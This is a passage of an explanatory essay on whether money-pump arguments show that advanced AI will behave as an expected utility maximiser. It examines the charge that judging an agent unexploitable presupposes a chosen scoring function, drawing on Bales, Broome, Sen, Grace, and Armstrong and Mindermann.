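# Exploitation and the choice of scoring function: can an agent be known to be unexploitable without first knowing what it wants?

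## What is the argument from unexploitability, and where is it said to be circular?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It applies to any agent, human or not, and defines the best act as the one with the highest average value, weighting each possible result by its probability. A familiar defence of the theory is that an agent whose preferences do not fit it can be exploited, because the agent will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain, although it could have stayed as it was. Researchers who try to foresee how advanced AI will behave have used this defence to predict that very capable systems will avoid being exploited and will therefore choose as the theory describes.

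The weak spot in the forecast is the word "worse", because nobody can call an agent worse off without a view of what counts as a loss. If that view has to come from the agent's own preferences, then anyone who calls the agent unexploitable seems to have already assumed the preferences that the argument was supposed to reveal.

### Utilities and scores

A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails is worth £3 on average, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. An agent that cared only about money, and valued every pound equally, would take it. Most agents care about other things too, so the theory replaces pounds with utilities, numbers that represent how desirable the agent finds each outcome. If the £4 is the agent's bus fare home, the agent might assign a utility of 10 to winning, 0 to declining the bet and −12 to losing and facing a long walk. The bet's average utility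 is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1, which is less than 0, so the agent does better to decline.

In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the actual one, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An expected utility maximiser is any agent whose choices fit this pattern for some Cr and some U. It need not do the sum, or hold the numbers anywhere inside it.

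A bystander who counted in pounds would think the agent with the bus fare had passed up £3. The bystander and the agent use different scoring functions. A scoring function, or score, is any ranking or numbering of outcomes that someone uses to decide what counts as a loss. The agent's utility function is a score that represents the agent's own preferences as numbers. The bystander's count in pounds is an outside score, which anyone can apply without asking what the agent wants.

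### The money pump

An agent might prefer a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It also prefers more money to less, but will pay a penny for any swap to something it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay 1p to swap the apple for a banana, 1p to swap the banana for a carrot, and 1p to swap the carrot for the apple. It ends up with the apple again, but has 3p less.

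Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump. Each trade is acceptable to the agent, but together they guarantee it a loss. An agent is exploitable if it will accept such a series when it could have avoided the loss. The fruit trader could have kept its apple and its pennies by refusing the first swap.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, swaps A for C and then C for B, and finally pays a small sum to swap B for A. That single payment is enough to exploit the agent, which now has what it started with but less money. In another version, a job candidate with cyclic preferences over three contracts pays a dean $20 for each swap. After paying $60, the candidate is back at the first contract, and the dean is suggesting the next one.

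Whether these stories describe a loss, as they all seem to, depends on the scoring function. Scoring the fruit episode in three different ways shows this.

| Score | Before the trades | After the trades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money alone | 0p | −3p | loss of 3p |
| The agent's stated preferences | an apple | the same apple, less 3p | worse off by 3p |
| Money, plus 2p for each change of fruit | 0p | 3 × 2p − 3p | gain of 3p |

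The behaviour is the same in every row. Under the last score the trader did as well as it could, since refusing every swap would have brought it nothing, stopping after one 1p, and stopping after two 2p. If a change of fruit is worth *v* pence, three paid swaps are worth 3(*v* − 1) pence in total. The money score is the case where *v* is zero. The total changes from a loss to a gain as *v* passes one penny, and the verdict changes with it. The last score also needs a finer outcome description (a choice of which differences between outcomes count), because it distinguishes an apple that the trader has traded away and recovered from one it never traded.

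The cyclic preferences in the middle row look unfit to serve as a score because they cannot rank the three fruits from best to worst. Every position the agent passed through also had an available alternative that it preferred: it preferred the banana at a cost of 1p to the apple it started with, the carrot at 2p to that banana, the apple at 3p to that carrot, and the original free apple to the apple at 3p. The last position counts as the loss because it differs from the first only in money. Each penny bought the agent something it preferred, but after spending three it had only the apple it started with. Judging this a loss requires only comparing an apple with the same apple less 3p, and the agent's preferences settle that comparison even though they cannot rank the fruits.

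### From a defence of rationality to a forecast about AI

Bales gives the fullest statement of the forecast about AI, though he rejects it. His paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, online 2023, print 2025) reconstructs the argument premise by premise. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can handle creative, scientific, economic, political and military thinking in a way at least roughly comparable to humans. He traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro, who hinted at it in 2008, and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky starts with a sceptic who asks why expected utility must be the best way to decide just because it appears in all the textbooks, and why an AI would care about academic fashion. Exploitation is supposed to supply a reason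 that does not depend on fashion.

The reconstruction begins with the mathematics of preferences between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 20% chance of staying dry and an 80% chance of getting wet. Bales defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one prospect to another if it is disposed to choose the first when both are on offer. Four conditions, or axioms, then constrain these preferences.

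- Completeness: faced with any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, then it likes A at least as well as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
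- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever third prospect fills up the remaining probability in both cases.

A representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The fruit trader violates transitivity, so no assignment of utilities to fruit and pence can represent the trader's preferences.

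The argument applies the theorem to AGI using three premises. The first, Exploitability, is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. The second, Avoidance, is that AGI will not be exploitable in this way, because developers and competition will push hard for competence and exploitability interferes with it. Together these imply that AGI will satisfy the axioms and so, by the theorem, will behave as if it maximised expected utility. The third premise, Informativeness, is needed to make this conclusion useful, and is that knowing AGI will behave this way helps people predict what it will do.

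Bales rejects all three. Nobody has supplied an exploitation argument for continuity, the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh its benefits, and one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

Harris, whose plain-language summary of the paper appeared at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, shortens the pump to two fruits. An agent pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange and $1 to swap back, and ends with its apple and $2 less. The shorter version makes it easier to see that the agent may have changed its mind between the trades, in which case it got what it wanted each time. We can't call the two trades a loss without saying which moment's preferences count.

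Moving the argument from philosophy to AI bears on the charge of circularity because it changes what the person making the argument has to know. Gustafsson uses money pumps to show that certain preferences are irrational, so he can stipulate the preferences by writing "suppose that you prefer A to B". *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) contrasts this with the claim among AI safety researchers that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy the axiom in question. Thornley adds that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because although the step from axioms to utilities is mathematics, the step from unexploitability to the axioms depends on substantive assumptions that may be false. Someone forecasting the behavior of a future system also cannot stipulate its preferences, and has to either find out what they are or show that they do not matter.

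Earlier statements of the argument tend not to address this. *There are no coherence theorems* collects several, including the claim that any system which does not act like an expected utility maximiser "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner", meaning that it ends up with less of something and no more of anything else. To measure the loss in resources is already to choose a score, one that suits an agent that wants pennies but not an agent that would gladly spend them on variety.

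### The charge of circularity

The explicit objection comes from a reader's comment on the announcement of Bales's paper on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate has taken place. The commenter wished the discussion of Avoidance had also covered the argument that if a particular observer cannot exploit an AI, that observer does well to model the AI as maximising utility. The commenter conceded that this argument, like other arguments for Avoidance, is "a little circular". Exploitation is relative to some scoring function, so the question remains how anyone learned that the agent is unexploitable relative to that function. The commenter still thought the argument had some substance, and gave the example of a weak chess player whose best model of a stronger player is to expect good moves.

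Bales objects to Informativeness, at the end of the argument, on the grounds that the utility function can be chosen freely. Even if AGI maximises expected utility, this predicts nothing until someone constrains the utilities. The commenter raises the same problem at the start of the argument, with Avoidance. If "unexploitable" means unexploitable by some score or other, Avoidance is true of every agent, including the fruit trader, and nothing interesting can follow from it. If it means unexploitable by one particular score, Avoidance has content, but someone must already have identified that score and have grounds for thinking that the agent is unexploitable by it.

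The argument may also conflate two scores. In the money pump against cyclic preferences, the agent loses by its own preferences. But the usual support for Avoidance appeals to competence, which developers judge by their own scores, such as tasks completed or money earned. A system could earn its owner a steady profit and still have cyclic preferences over things that nobody offers to trade with it. Its record would show that it avoids losing money, but not that its own preferences satisfy the axioms, as the representation theorem requires.

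### Three claims inside one objection

The comment runs together three claims, which differ a good deal in how much damage they do.

Relativity is the claim that exploitation is always exploitation by some score. This is true by definition, and the table above illustrates it. The score need not be money. An agent with cyclic preferences might go round the cycle in thought before it acts, planning to choose the apple, then the banana, then the carrot, then the apple again, and never settling. It loses no money this way, but it loses time that it could have spent looking for something better than all three. Scoring the agent by thinking time gives the same verdict as scoring it by money, so a change of score does not always change the answer.

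The stronger knowledge claim, that one must know the relevant score to know that an agent is unexploitable, does not follow from relativity. How much one must know also depends on the verdict. To show that the fruit trader is exploitable, one needs only the record of a single loop and the fact that the trader would rather have an apple than have the same apple and be 3p poorer. To show that an agent is unexploitable, one must rule out every loop. With three goods there are three pairs to check, and with a hundred there are 4,950, not counting gambles over the goods. An observer who checks the preferences one by one therefore needs to know nearly all of them to show that the agent is unexploitable.

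An observer who knows that a program assigns a fixed number to every outcome and always picks the highest can be sure, without knowing any of the numbers, that no circle of choices will leave it worse off by those numbers. This refutes the strict form of the knowledge claim. But it does little to help the argument from unexploitability, because such a program is already an expected utility maximiser, at least where outcomes are certain. The observer learned this from the program's design, so the later discovery that it cannot be pumped added nothing.

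The fitting claim is that choosing a score to match the behaviour guarantees the verdict that the agent is unexploitable. If whatever the agent did is given a positive value and everything it might have done instead is given zero, the agent comes out as a perfect maximiser. Valuing each change of fruit at 2p is a mild case of this, if the only reason for choosing 2p is that the agent was seen paying 1p. Harris observes that utility functions built in this way do not let anyone predict what the agent will choose. This is the most destructive of the three claims, because if the score follows the behaviour, every agent will be found unexploitable and the finding carries no information.

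### Why relativity is not yet a vicious circle

A circular argument is vicious when its premises already include its conclusion. The conclusion here is about the *form* of the agent's preferences, namely that they satisfy the four axioms and so a utility function can represent them. A test for exploitation has to assume something about the *content* of those preferences, for instance that the agent prefers a banana to an apple. One can assume this without assuming that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.

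In the fruit trader's case, the test takes four preferences as inputs: banana over apple, carrot over banana, apple over carrot, and more money over less when the fruit is the same. These preferences don't assign numbers to the fruits, and no numbers could fit them, since *u* would have to satisfy *u*(banana) > *u*(apple), *u*(carrot) > *u*(banana) and *u*(apple) > *u*(carrot), which together make *u*(apple) greater than itself. The test finds a cycle here but could have found none with other inputs, so it does not assume that the preferences have the right form.

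Similarly, we can tell from a sports season's results alone whether the players can be ranked so that each one beat everyone below them, without first assuming that such a ranking exists. If Ann beat Ben, Ben beat Cat and Cat beat Ann, no such ranking is possible.

The relativity claim is therefore harmless by itself. But a full list of an agent's preferences makes the talk of exploitation unnecessary. Anyone who has the list can check it for cycles directly, as one checks the results table, without asking whether the agent would ever fall for a pump. The argument from unexploitability is useful only when the list is missing or incomplete, as it is for anyone trying to forecast the behaviour of a system that does not exist yet. But the knowledge claim is also strongest in that case, because it is hard to see how one could know that an agent avoids all losses by the standard of a list one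 does not have.

Replies to the charge of circularity differ mainly in where they find the score. Some take it from outside the agent, some cover a whole class of scores at once, some rely on the agent's origins, and some settle for what a single observer can establish. For each reply, we can ask how much it has to assume about the agent's aims and how much follows from those assumptions. In the fruit case, a taste for variety would explain the trades, so we can conclude nothing without assuming something about the trader's aims. But if we assume only that the trader cares about fruit and pence, and not about the swapping, we can conclude that no fixed utilities over fruit and pence represent its choices.

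## Can a choice of score make any behaviour look unexploitable?

Any behaviour can be made to look unexploitable if nothing limits the choice of score. Someone who has watched an agent act can always write down a score on which its behaviour comes out best. Whatever history of actions the agent produces, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that it "could have a utility function that rates that history higher" than any other. A score that rates the same history lower than any other would make the behaviour come out worst.

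### The same acts as the best and the worst

Suppose an agent has a left button and a right button and will press twice, so four histories are possible. It presses left, then right. Here are three ways to score the histories.

| History | Fitted score | Reversed score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left, right (what the agent did) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| right, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
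| right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the fitted score, the agent's sequence does better than every other. Multiplying the fitted scores by −1 makes the agent's sequence the only one that loses anything, and the agent could have avoided that loss by pressing any other sequence. Under the constant score, no sequence loses anything.

These scores attach to finished histories and leave out chance. To cover a world with dice and weather in it, we can score each act instead. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and π(*h*) the act that the agent would take after *h*. Then define

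*u*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

Over *T* steps the agent scores *T* points whatever happens, and any policy that might depart from π has a lower expected score. The agent therefore maximises expected utility, and by this score nobody can lead it into a loss. If the sign of the score is reversed, the agent is certain to score −*T*, though it could have scored 0 by taking a different action at every step (provided one was always available). Because this loss is both certain and avoidable, the agent is as exploitable as an agent can be by the reversed score.

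If each of the four button histories is given either 0 or 1, there are 16 ways to score them. The agent's sequence is among the best in nine of these and among the worst in nine, with the two constant scores counted in both groups. The numbers must match because swapping the 0s and 1s turns every score that puts the sequence among the best into one that puts it among the worst. Every agent is unexploitable by some score and a complete failure by some other score.

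Nobody can fill in the fitted column without first knowing what the agent did. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum post, grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a utility function of this kind, but adds that the function is as poor a theory of the object as "a witch did it". Its example is a robot that only twitches. One could predict the robot with a program that repeatedly prints "twitch", or with a program that models the whole world and picks whichever behaviour the fitted score ranks highest. The second program would be longer and no more accurate. Bales's objection to Informativeness depends on the same freedom to fit a score to behaviour. That freedom also undercuts the support for Avoidance, because a system needs no competence to avoid losses as measured by a score copied from its own acts.

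### What the outcome descriptions contribute

The fitted score succeeds because it treats every history as a separate outcome, so no outcome appears in more than one choice. When outcomes do recur, consistency rules out some patterns of choice. Three options form three pairs, and an agent that always has a strict preference can choose between them in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Six of these patterns correspond to a ranking of the options, and the other two are cycles. The share that fits a ranking falls quickly as options are added.

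| Options | Pairs | Patterns of strict choice | Patterns that fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 |

An agent that tossed a coin for each pair of ten options would produce a transitive pattern about once in ten million tries.

All this depends on the descriptions of the outcomes remaining fixed. The philosopher John Broome illustrated this with a traveller called Maurice, who is a central example in Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains, though he considers it cultured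 to choose Rome over them. These preferences form a circle, even though Maurice has a sensible reason for each.

The usual rescue is to say that "home" was two outcomes all along: home when Rome was on offer, and home when mountaineering was on offer. Maurice can then rank them in the order

home (Rome on offer), Rome, mountaineering, home (mountaineering on offer).

With one option split in two, his three choices form a chain rather than a loop, and some ranking of the four outcomes would fit any answers he gave to the three questions. Reversing all his answers gives the other circular pattern, which fits the reverse of the order above. Transitivity had excluded only these two of the eight patterns, so none is now ruled out.

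One can generalise the trick by making the whole menu part of each option's description, so that "an apple from a bowl of ten pears and one apple" differs from "an apple from a bowl of ten pears and two apples". No option then appears on more than one menu. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) show in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* that breaching the standard consistency conditions then becomes logically impossible, and that the conditions lose their interest as a result.

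Maurice can still lose money even though his ranking is now transitive. Suppose he holds a ticket for the mountains. He pays a penny to change it for Rome and another to change Rome for staying at home. Then someone offers him the mountains again, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third penny to go to the mountains. He has his first ticket back and is 3p poorer. If he had foreseen the last offer, he could have declined the earlier ones. To deny that he lost anything, his defender needs to re-describe the outcomes a second time and distinguish the ticket he recovered from the one he started with, as with the fruit trader's apple.

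### Broome's emptiness problem

Broome asked where re-description should stop. If any difference between two situations may count as a difference between outcomes, transitivity rules nothing out. He was arguing against moderate Humeans, followers of David Hume who hold that preferences are irrational only when they conflict with one another. On this view, practical rationality consists entirely of consistency conditions such as transitivity, so if those conditions rule nothing out, neither does practical rationality.

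Filipović gives a less appealing example than Maurice. Herb wants only a high return on his shares, but he has odd feelings about which shares are next to each other. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, which hardly anyone would call sensible. But if we count Fiat beside Renault and Fiat beside Volkswagen as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

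Broome offered two ways to avoid this. The first counts two situations as different outcomes exactly when they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. The second leaves the descriptions alone and requires a rational agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Broome thought the two were essentially equivalent. Both require some fact, which he called a justifier, to make the preference rational, and he tied justifiers to whatever changes how good an outcome is. Maurice has a justifier if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, while Herb presumably has none.

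A Humean cannot accept either remedy, because each implies that someone could be irrational to prefer one way of staying at home to another, however well that preference fitted with the person's other preferences. Broome therefore concluded that anyone who wants transitivity to rule something out has to go beyond Humeanism. Someone forecasting an AI's behaviour faces the same problem, because using either remedy means claiming to know which differences the AI could reasonably care about, which is already a claim about its score.

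Filipović doubts that anyone can say what the justifiers are. In his version of the example, Maurice would stay at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it after turning down the real ones. We can't tell whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse unless we already know whether Maurice may treat staying at home after turning down the mountains as different from staying at home otherwise. The justifier was meant to settle that question. Filipović also asks what Maurice would gain by ignoring a difference that matters to him.

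### Replies that leave the descriptions to the agent

In 1996 James Dreier tried to defend the Humean position by considering preferences that no choice can express. Maurice can never choose between home with Rome on offer and mountaineering, because if the alternative to home is mountaineering, it isn't Rome. But he can imagine the comparison and say which he would like better. According to Filipović, Dreier holds that Maurice's preferences are transitive only if these imagined preferences are consistent with his others.

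The transitivity test is stricter than it may seem. Four outcomes make six pairs, and Maurice can actually face only three of them. He could rank the outcomes in the other three pairs, which he can only imagine, in eight ways, but only one fits the ranking that his actual choices require. Transitivity excludes the other seven, but they concern only imagined choices, so no trader or observer of his choices will encounter them.

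Filipović objects that Herb could pass the test too. If asked, Herb would quite plausibly prefer Fiat beside Renault to Volkswagen, and he could also have the other imagined preferences that the test requires. Passing would not make his choices look any less circular.

Others accept that decision theory cannot answer the question by itself. Philip Pettit, writing in 1991, distinguished outcomes by their properties (such as cowardice, perhaps, in Maurice's case) and concluded that decision theory is not an autonomous discipline. Mamou, in a reply to Broome that Filipović dates to 2020, argues that every application of the theory assumes a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent. Maurice may treat either the three-outcome description or the four-outcome one as complete, but not both, so he cannot switch to a finer description whenever his preferences turn out to be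 circular. Deciding which description is right requires a separate theory of representation, and on Mamou's account Broome was wrong to blame decision theory, or the Humean, for lacking one.

Mamou's reply rules out changing descriptions halfway through, but not starting with a peculiar one. Filipović points out that Herb starts with one, because he cares which shares are next to each other and so his complete description has four outcomes. Filipović traces the problem to a double evaluation. If the agent's interests decide both what the outcomes are and how they rank, the outcomes will nearly always be described in a way that makes the ranking transitive. If something else decides what the outcomes are, we need a further theory of what is worth caring about. He suggests refusing the finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required only in some domains. He remarks that money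 pumps could help justify transitivity only if the right descriptions were those of exchangeable commodities, where a Fiat share counts as the same outcome whatever was next to it on the list.

Mamou's division of labour may be good enough as an answer to Broome. But it is a concession for the argument from unexploitability, because it means that nobody can judge whether an agent is consistent until someone has said what the agent cares about.

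### Sen's apple

The economist Amartya Sen came to a similar view from the theory of choice, which starts from what people pick rather than what they prefer. Economists had long tested whether choices were consistent by comparing what people pick from different menus. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called this idea "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

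In one of his examples, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and out of politeness takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. These choices are reasonable, but they break one of the weakest consistency conditions that economists use. Under that condition, someone who picks *x* and rejects *y* from a small menu should not switch to *y* when options are added and *x* is still available.

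A host could make money from a guest who is embarrassed to hold the last apple. With two apples in the basket, the guest pays a penny to have one. The host then removes the other, and the guest, now holding the last apple, pays a penny to put it back. The guest ends up with no apple and 2p less. An observer who counts only apples and pence will see a money pump, but one who also counts good manners may think the guest paid a fair price for them.

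Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, tried to reconcile Sen's criticism with the standard theory by including external norms in the model. A norm is a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one must not take from that menu. Sen's guest follows a norm with a single pair, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is nothing or one apple. Choices are rational given a norm if there is some relation of "at least as good as" such that, on every menu, the agent takes exactly those permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option. The guest's choices meet this condition, because taking nothing is the only permitted option on the smaller menu, and on the larger one the guest can follow a plain preference for apples. If the list is empty, the model reduces to the standard theory.

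Their theorems identify exactly which patterns of choice are rational given a norm, and they rule out some patterns once the norm is fixed. But the model allows any norm that permits at least one option on each menu, which brings back the emptiness problem. If a norm forbids everything the agent did not choose, only the options it chose remain on each menu, and a relation that rates everything equally good will rationalise all of its choices. The norm must therefore come from somewhere other than the choices it is used to justify.

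Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people who care about a norm don't always obey it. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party, though they would never take the last pear. Their own model specifies, for each option, which menus make no difference to it. The model reduces to the ordinary theory if no menu ever makes a difference, and allows any choices at all if every menu does. Most real cases fall in between. The model takes this specification as given, and it cannot be worked out from the choices alone. They conclude that Sen's main point still holds despite such repairs, including their own.

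They also discuss an older case in which the missing element is a belief. A diner offered steak or fish orders fish, then learns that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and fried snails, and switches to steak. In the diner's experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and a good restaurant will know how to cook a steak. The diner wanted the same things throughout, but an observer who knew exactly how much the diner liked a good steak, a bad steak and fish could still have mistaken the change of order for an inconsistency.

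### The dispute about AI

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the fitted score to argue against the idea that advanced AI must pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs his argument before answering it. Any observable sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, so knowing that a creature does this implies nothing about how it will behave. In particular, it does not imply that the creature will steer towards goals in the ordinary sense. It also does not imply that the creature is dangerous, since harmless behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility too. Grace notes that Richard Ngo, another researcher, agrees with Shah. One of her illustrations is a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The airline could claim to have pumped the traveller for money, but the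 traveller only wanted to visit Paris and come home.

Knowing what an agent would do, as well as what it has done, does not by itself rule out any behaviour, because the score *u*(*h*, *a*) above already covers the agent's act after every possible history, including those that never occur. Counterfactual choices can rule out behaviour only if the same outcome appears in several of them. Suppose an agent would take one complete future over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. No score over futures fits these choices unless the description of each future includes what else was on offer. The same goes for gambles. If an agent takes A over B, but takes a 10% chance of B over a 10% chance of A when the other 90% is the same in both, no utilities for A and B fit both choices, because the two expected utilities differ by 0.1 × (U(A) − U(B)), which must have the same sign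 as U(A) − U(B). Full counterfactual knowledge therefore weakens Shah's result only when combined with a rule that limits how finely outcomes can be distinguished.

Another way to restore content to the claim that an agent is unexploitable is to let the score depend only on the state of the world at each moment, and not on the path between states. This rules out a great deal, including the trip to Paris. If a day in Paris always has the same value, and so does a day at home, then the traveller should not have paid to leave Paris if it is better, and should not have paid to go there if it is not. A restriction that makes every holiday a mistake is too strict for people, and we would need a reason to think that it suited an AI. It is also easy to evade if the state can include the traveller's memories, because being at home after seeing Paris is then a different state from being at home before,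 and enough memory puts the whole history back into the state. The restriction also allows the constant score, under which no path is ever a loss.

Grace's reply allows any score, but she argues that finding one that fits an agent's behaviour does not make the agent coherent, because coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has. Her example is a program, Assistant-Bot, that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that looks no better than the one it had at $5. An observer could suppose that Assistant-Bot likes agreeing to things, or likes gym costs with a larger sum of prime factors. But if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting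 a dollar a week by its own preferences, whatever score the observer finds.

Grace imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to show that inner preferences can differ even when behaviour is the same. One couple is happy to sit there. The other cannot agree whether to drive to the mountains or to the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but the second will probably move off once the couple stop quarrelling. Grace also claims that conflicts of this kind tend to push agents towards coherence. The first point alone is enough to block Shah's conclusion about agents with real preferences, because the score fitted to their behaviour is usually not their own.

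She concedes that it is not obvious what inside a creature corresponds to a preference, and that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has no such thing. She also concedes that odd preferences can be coherent. For example, a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days feels no internal pressure to change. Her reply therefore rules out strange outcome descriptions that an observer has made up, but not those that are the agent's own.

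### What the freedom to choose a score establishes

The fitting claim is correct. An observer who can choose both the score and the outcome descriptions after the event can reach any verdict on any behaviour, whether the verdict is wrongdoing or success.

Some verdicts about exploitability are still better than others. If Assistant-Bot has the preferences that Grace supposes, it is exploitable as judged by those preferences, whether or not anyone knows it. The construction casts doubt on whether anyone could know this from behaviour alone.

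Even there it does not show that one must know an agent's preferences before judging whether the agent is consistent. If an observer knew only that Maurice did not mind what else was on offer when he stayed at home, the observer could conclude from his three choices that no ranking fitted them, without knowing in advance whether he liked Rome. This assumption about which differences Maurice ignores is much weaker than a list of what he wants. But it is still an assumption about what he cares about, and the observer cannot infer it from his choices, because he would have made the same ones if he had minded.

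## Can the agent's aims be read off its behaviour first?

We often learn what someone wants by watching them, but this requires assuming something about how well their behaviour serves their aims, which is what a test for exploitation is supposed to find out. If the fruit trader's other dealings showed that it cared about fruit and pence but not about swapping, its three paid swaps would count as a loss by its own standard. But to infer those aims, we would already have to assume something about how well its behaviour serves them.

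*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that routinely infer preferences from behaviour. Economists call the method dynamic discrete choice. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to collect a given reward. Both fields assume that people maximise their expected reward over time. This assumption can work well in practice. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16–24%.

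People in the same situation don't always choose alike, so economists add random shocks to their tastes, which the person feels and the observer cannot see. In the most common version, the chance of choosing *a* over *b* is

exp(Q(*a*)/σ) / [exp(Q(*a*)/σ) + exp(Q(*b*)/σ)]

where Q is the long-run value of each option and σ is the size of the shocks. Computer scientists use the same formula, under the name Boltzmann rationality, for an agent with steady tastes that makes mistakes, though fewer when they would be costly. The formula therefore fits both a perfect maximiser whose tastes fluctuate and an imperfect one whose tastes don't. The first never loses by its own standard at the time of choosing, while the second sometimes does.

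Evidence can still count against the model. If the trader puts fixed values on the three fruits and the shocks are independent, the chance of one complete cycle of choices is at most ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and the chance of ten cycles in a row is less than one in a billion. An observer who saw ten would have to drop at least one of these assumptions. But the poor fit wouldn't show whether the trader is bad at pursuing fixed aims or likes variety.

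### A planner applied to a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how far this ambiguity goes in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner *p* contains all of the agent's skill and biases. It turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that names an action for every situation, so the agent's behaviour is π = *p*(*R*).

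They also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy π and how the world responds to every action. Such an observer can predict everything the agent will do, so further watching would add nothing. The observer only has to split π into *p* and *R*.

**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

**Proof.** Let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Then *p*(*R*) = π.

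Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, but the ambiguity it reveals is worse than the kinds researchers had already studied. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) discusses two of those kinds, the constant score and the rescaling of rewards. Rescaling is harmless because it keeps the ranking of outcomes the same. An observer can resolve some of the other ambiguities by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments, but this need not help if the agent may not be optimal.

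In the smallest case, an agent picks *a* when it could have had *b*, and would do so every time.

| What the agent values | How it chooses | Points from *a* | Points from *b* | Result by its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* more than *b* | takes the highest | 1 | 0 | unexploited |
| *b* more than *a* | takes the lowest | −1 | 0 | loses 1 point every time |
| nothing | takes *a* from habit | 0 | 0 | has nothing to lose |

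A consistency check would not detect the agent in the middle row, which is a perfect self-defeater. If we add a third option *c* that it values even more than *b*, it will pick *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *a* over *c*. Those choices are transitive because reversing a ranking produces another ranking. Someone who knew what the agent valued could charge it a penny to swap *c* for *a*, but to anyone else the agent would seem to be buying what it likes.

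We can avoid the problem by defining preference as a disposition to choose, as Bales does. Then an agent that reliably picks *a* over *b* prefers *a*, and a self-defeater is impossible by definition. We can then look for cycles without knowing anything about the agent's inner aims, provided we have settled how to describe the options. But this definition leaves little room for mistakes. A chess player who overlooks an attack on the queen would count as having preferred to lose it, unless we also say what the player believed, and we would have to infer those beliefs from behaviour too. The forecast that developers and competition will drive out blunders makes sense only if what an agent does can differ from what it is trying to do.

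### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference does not single out the planner-reward pair that matches human judgements about what the agent wants and where it goes wrong. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

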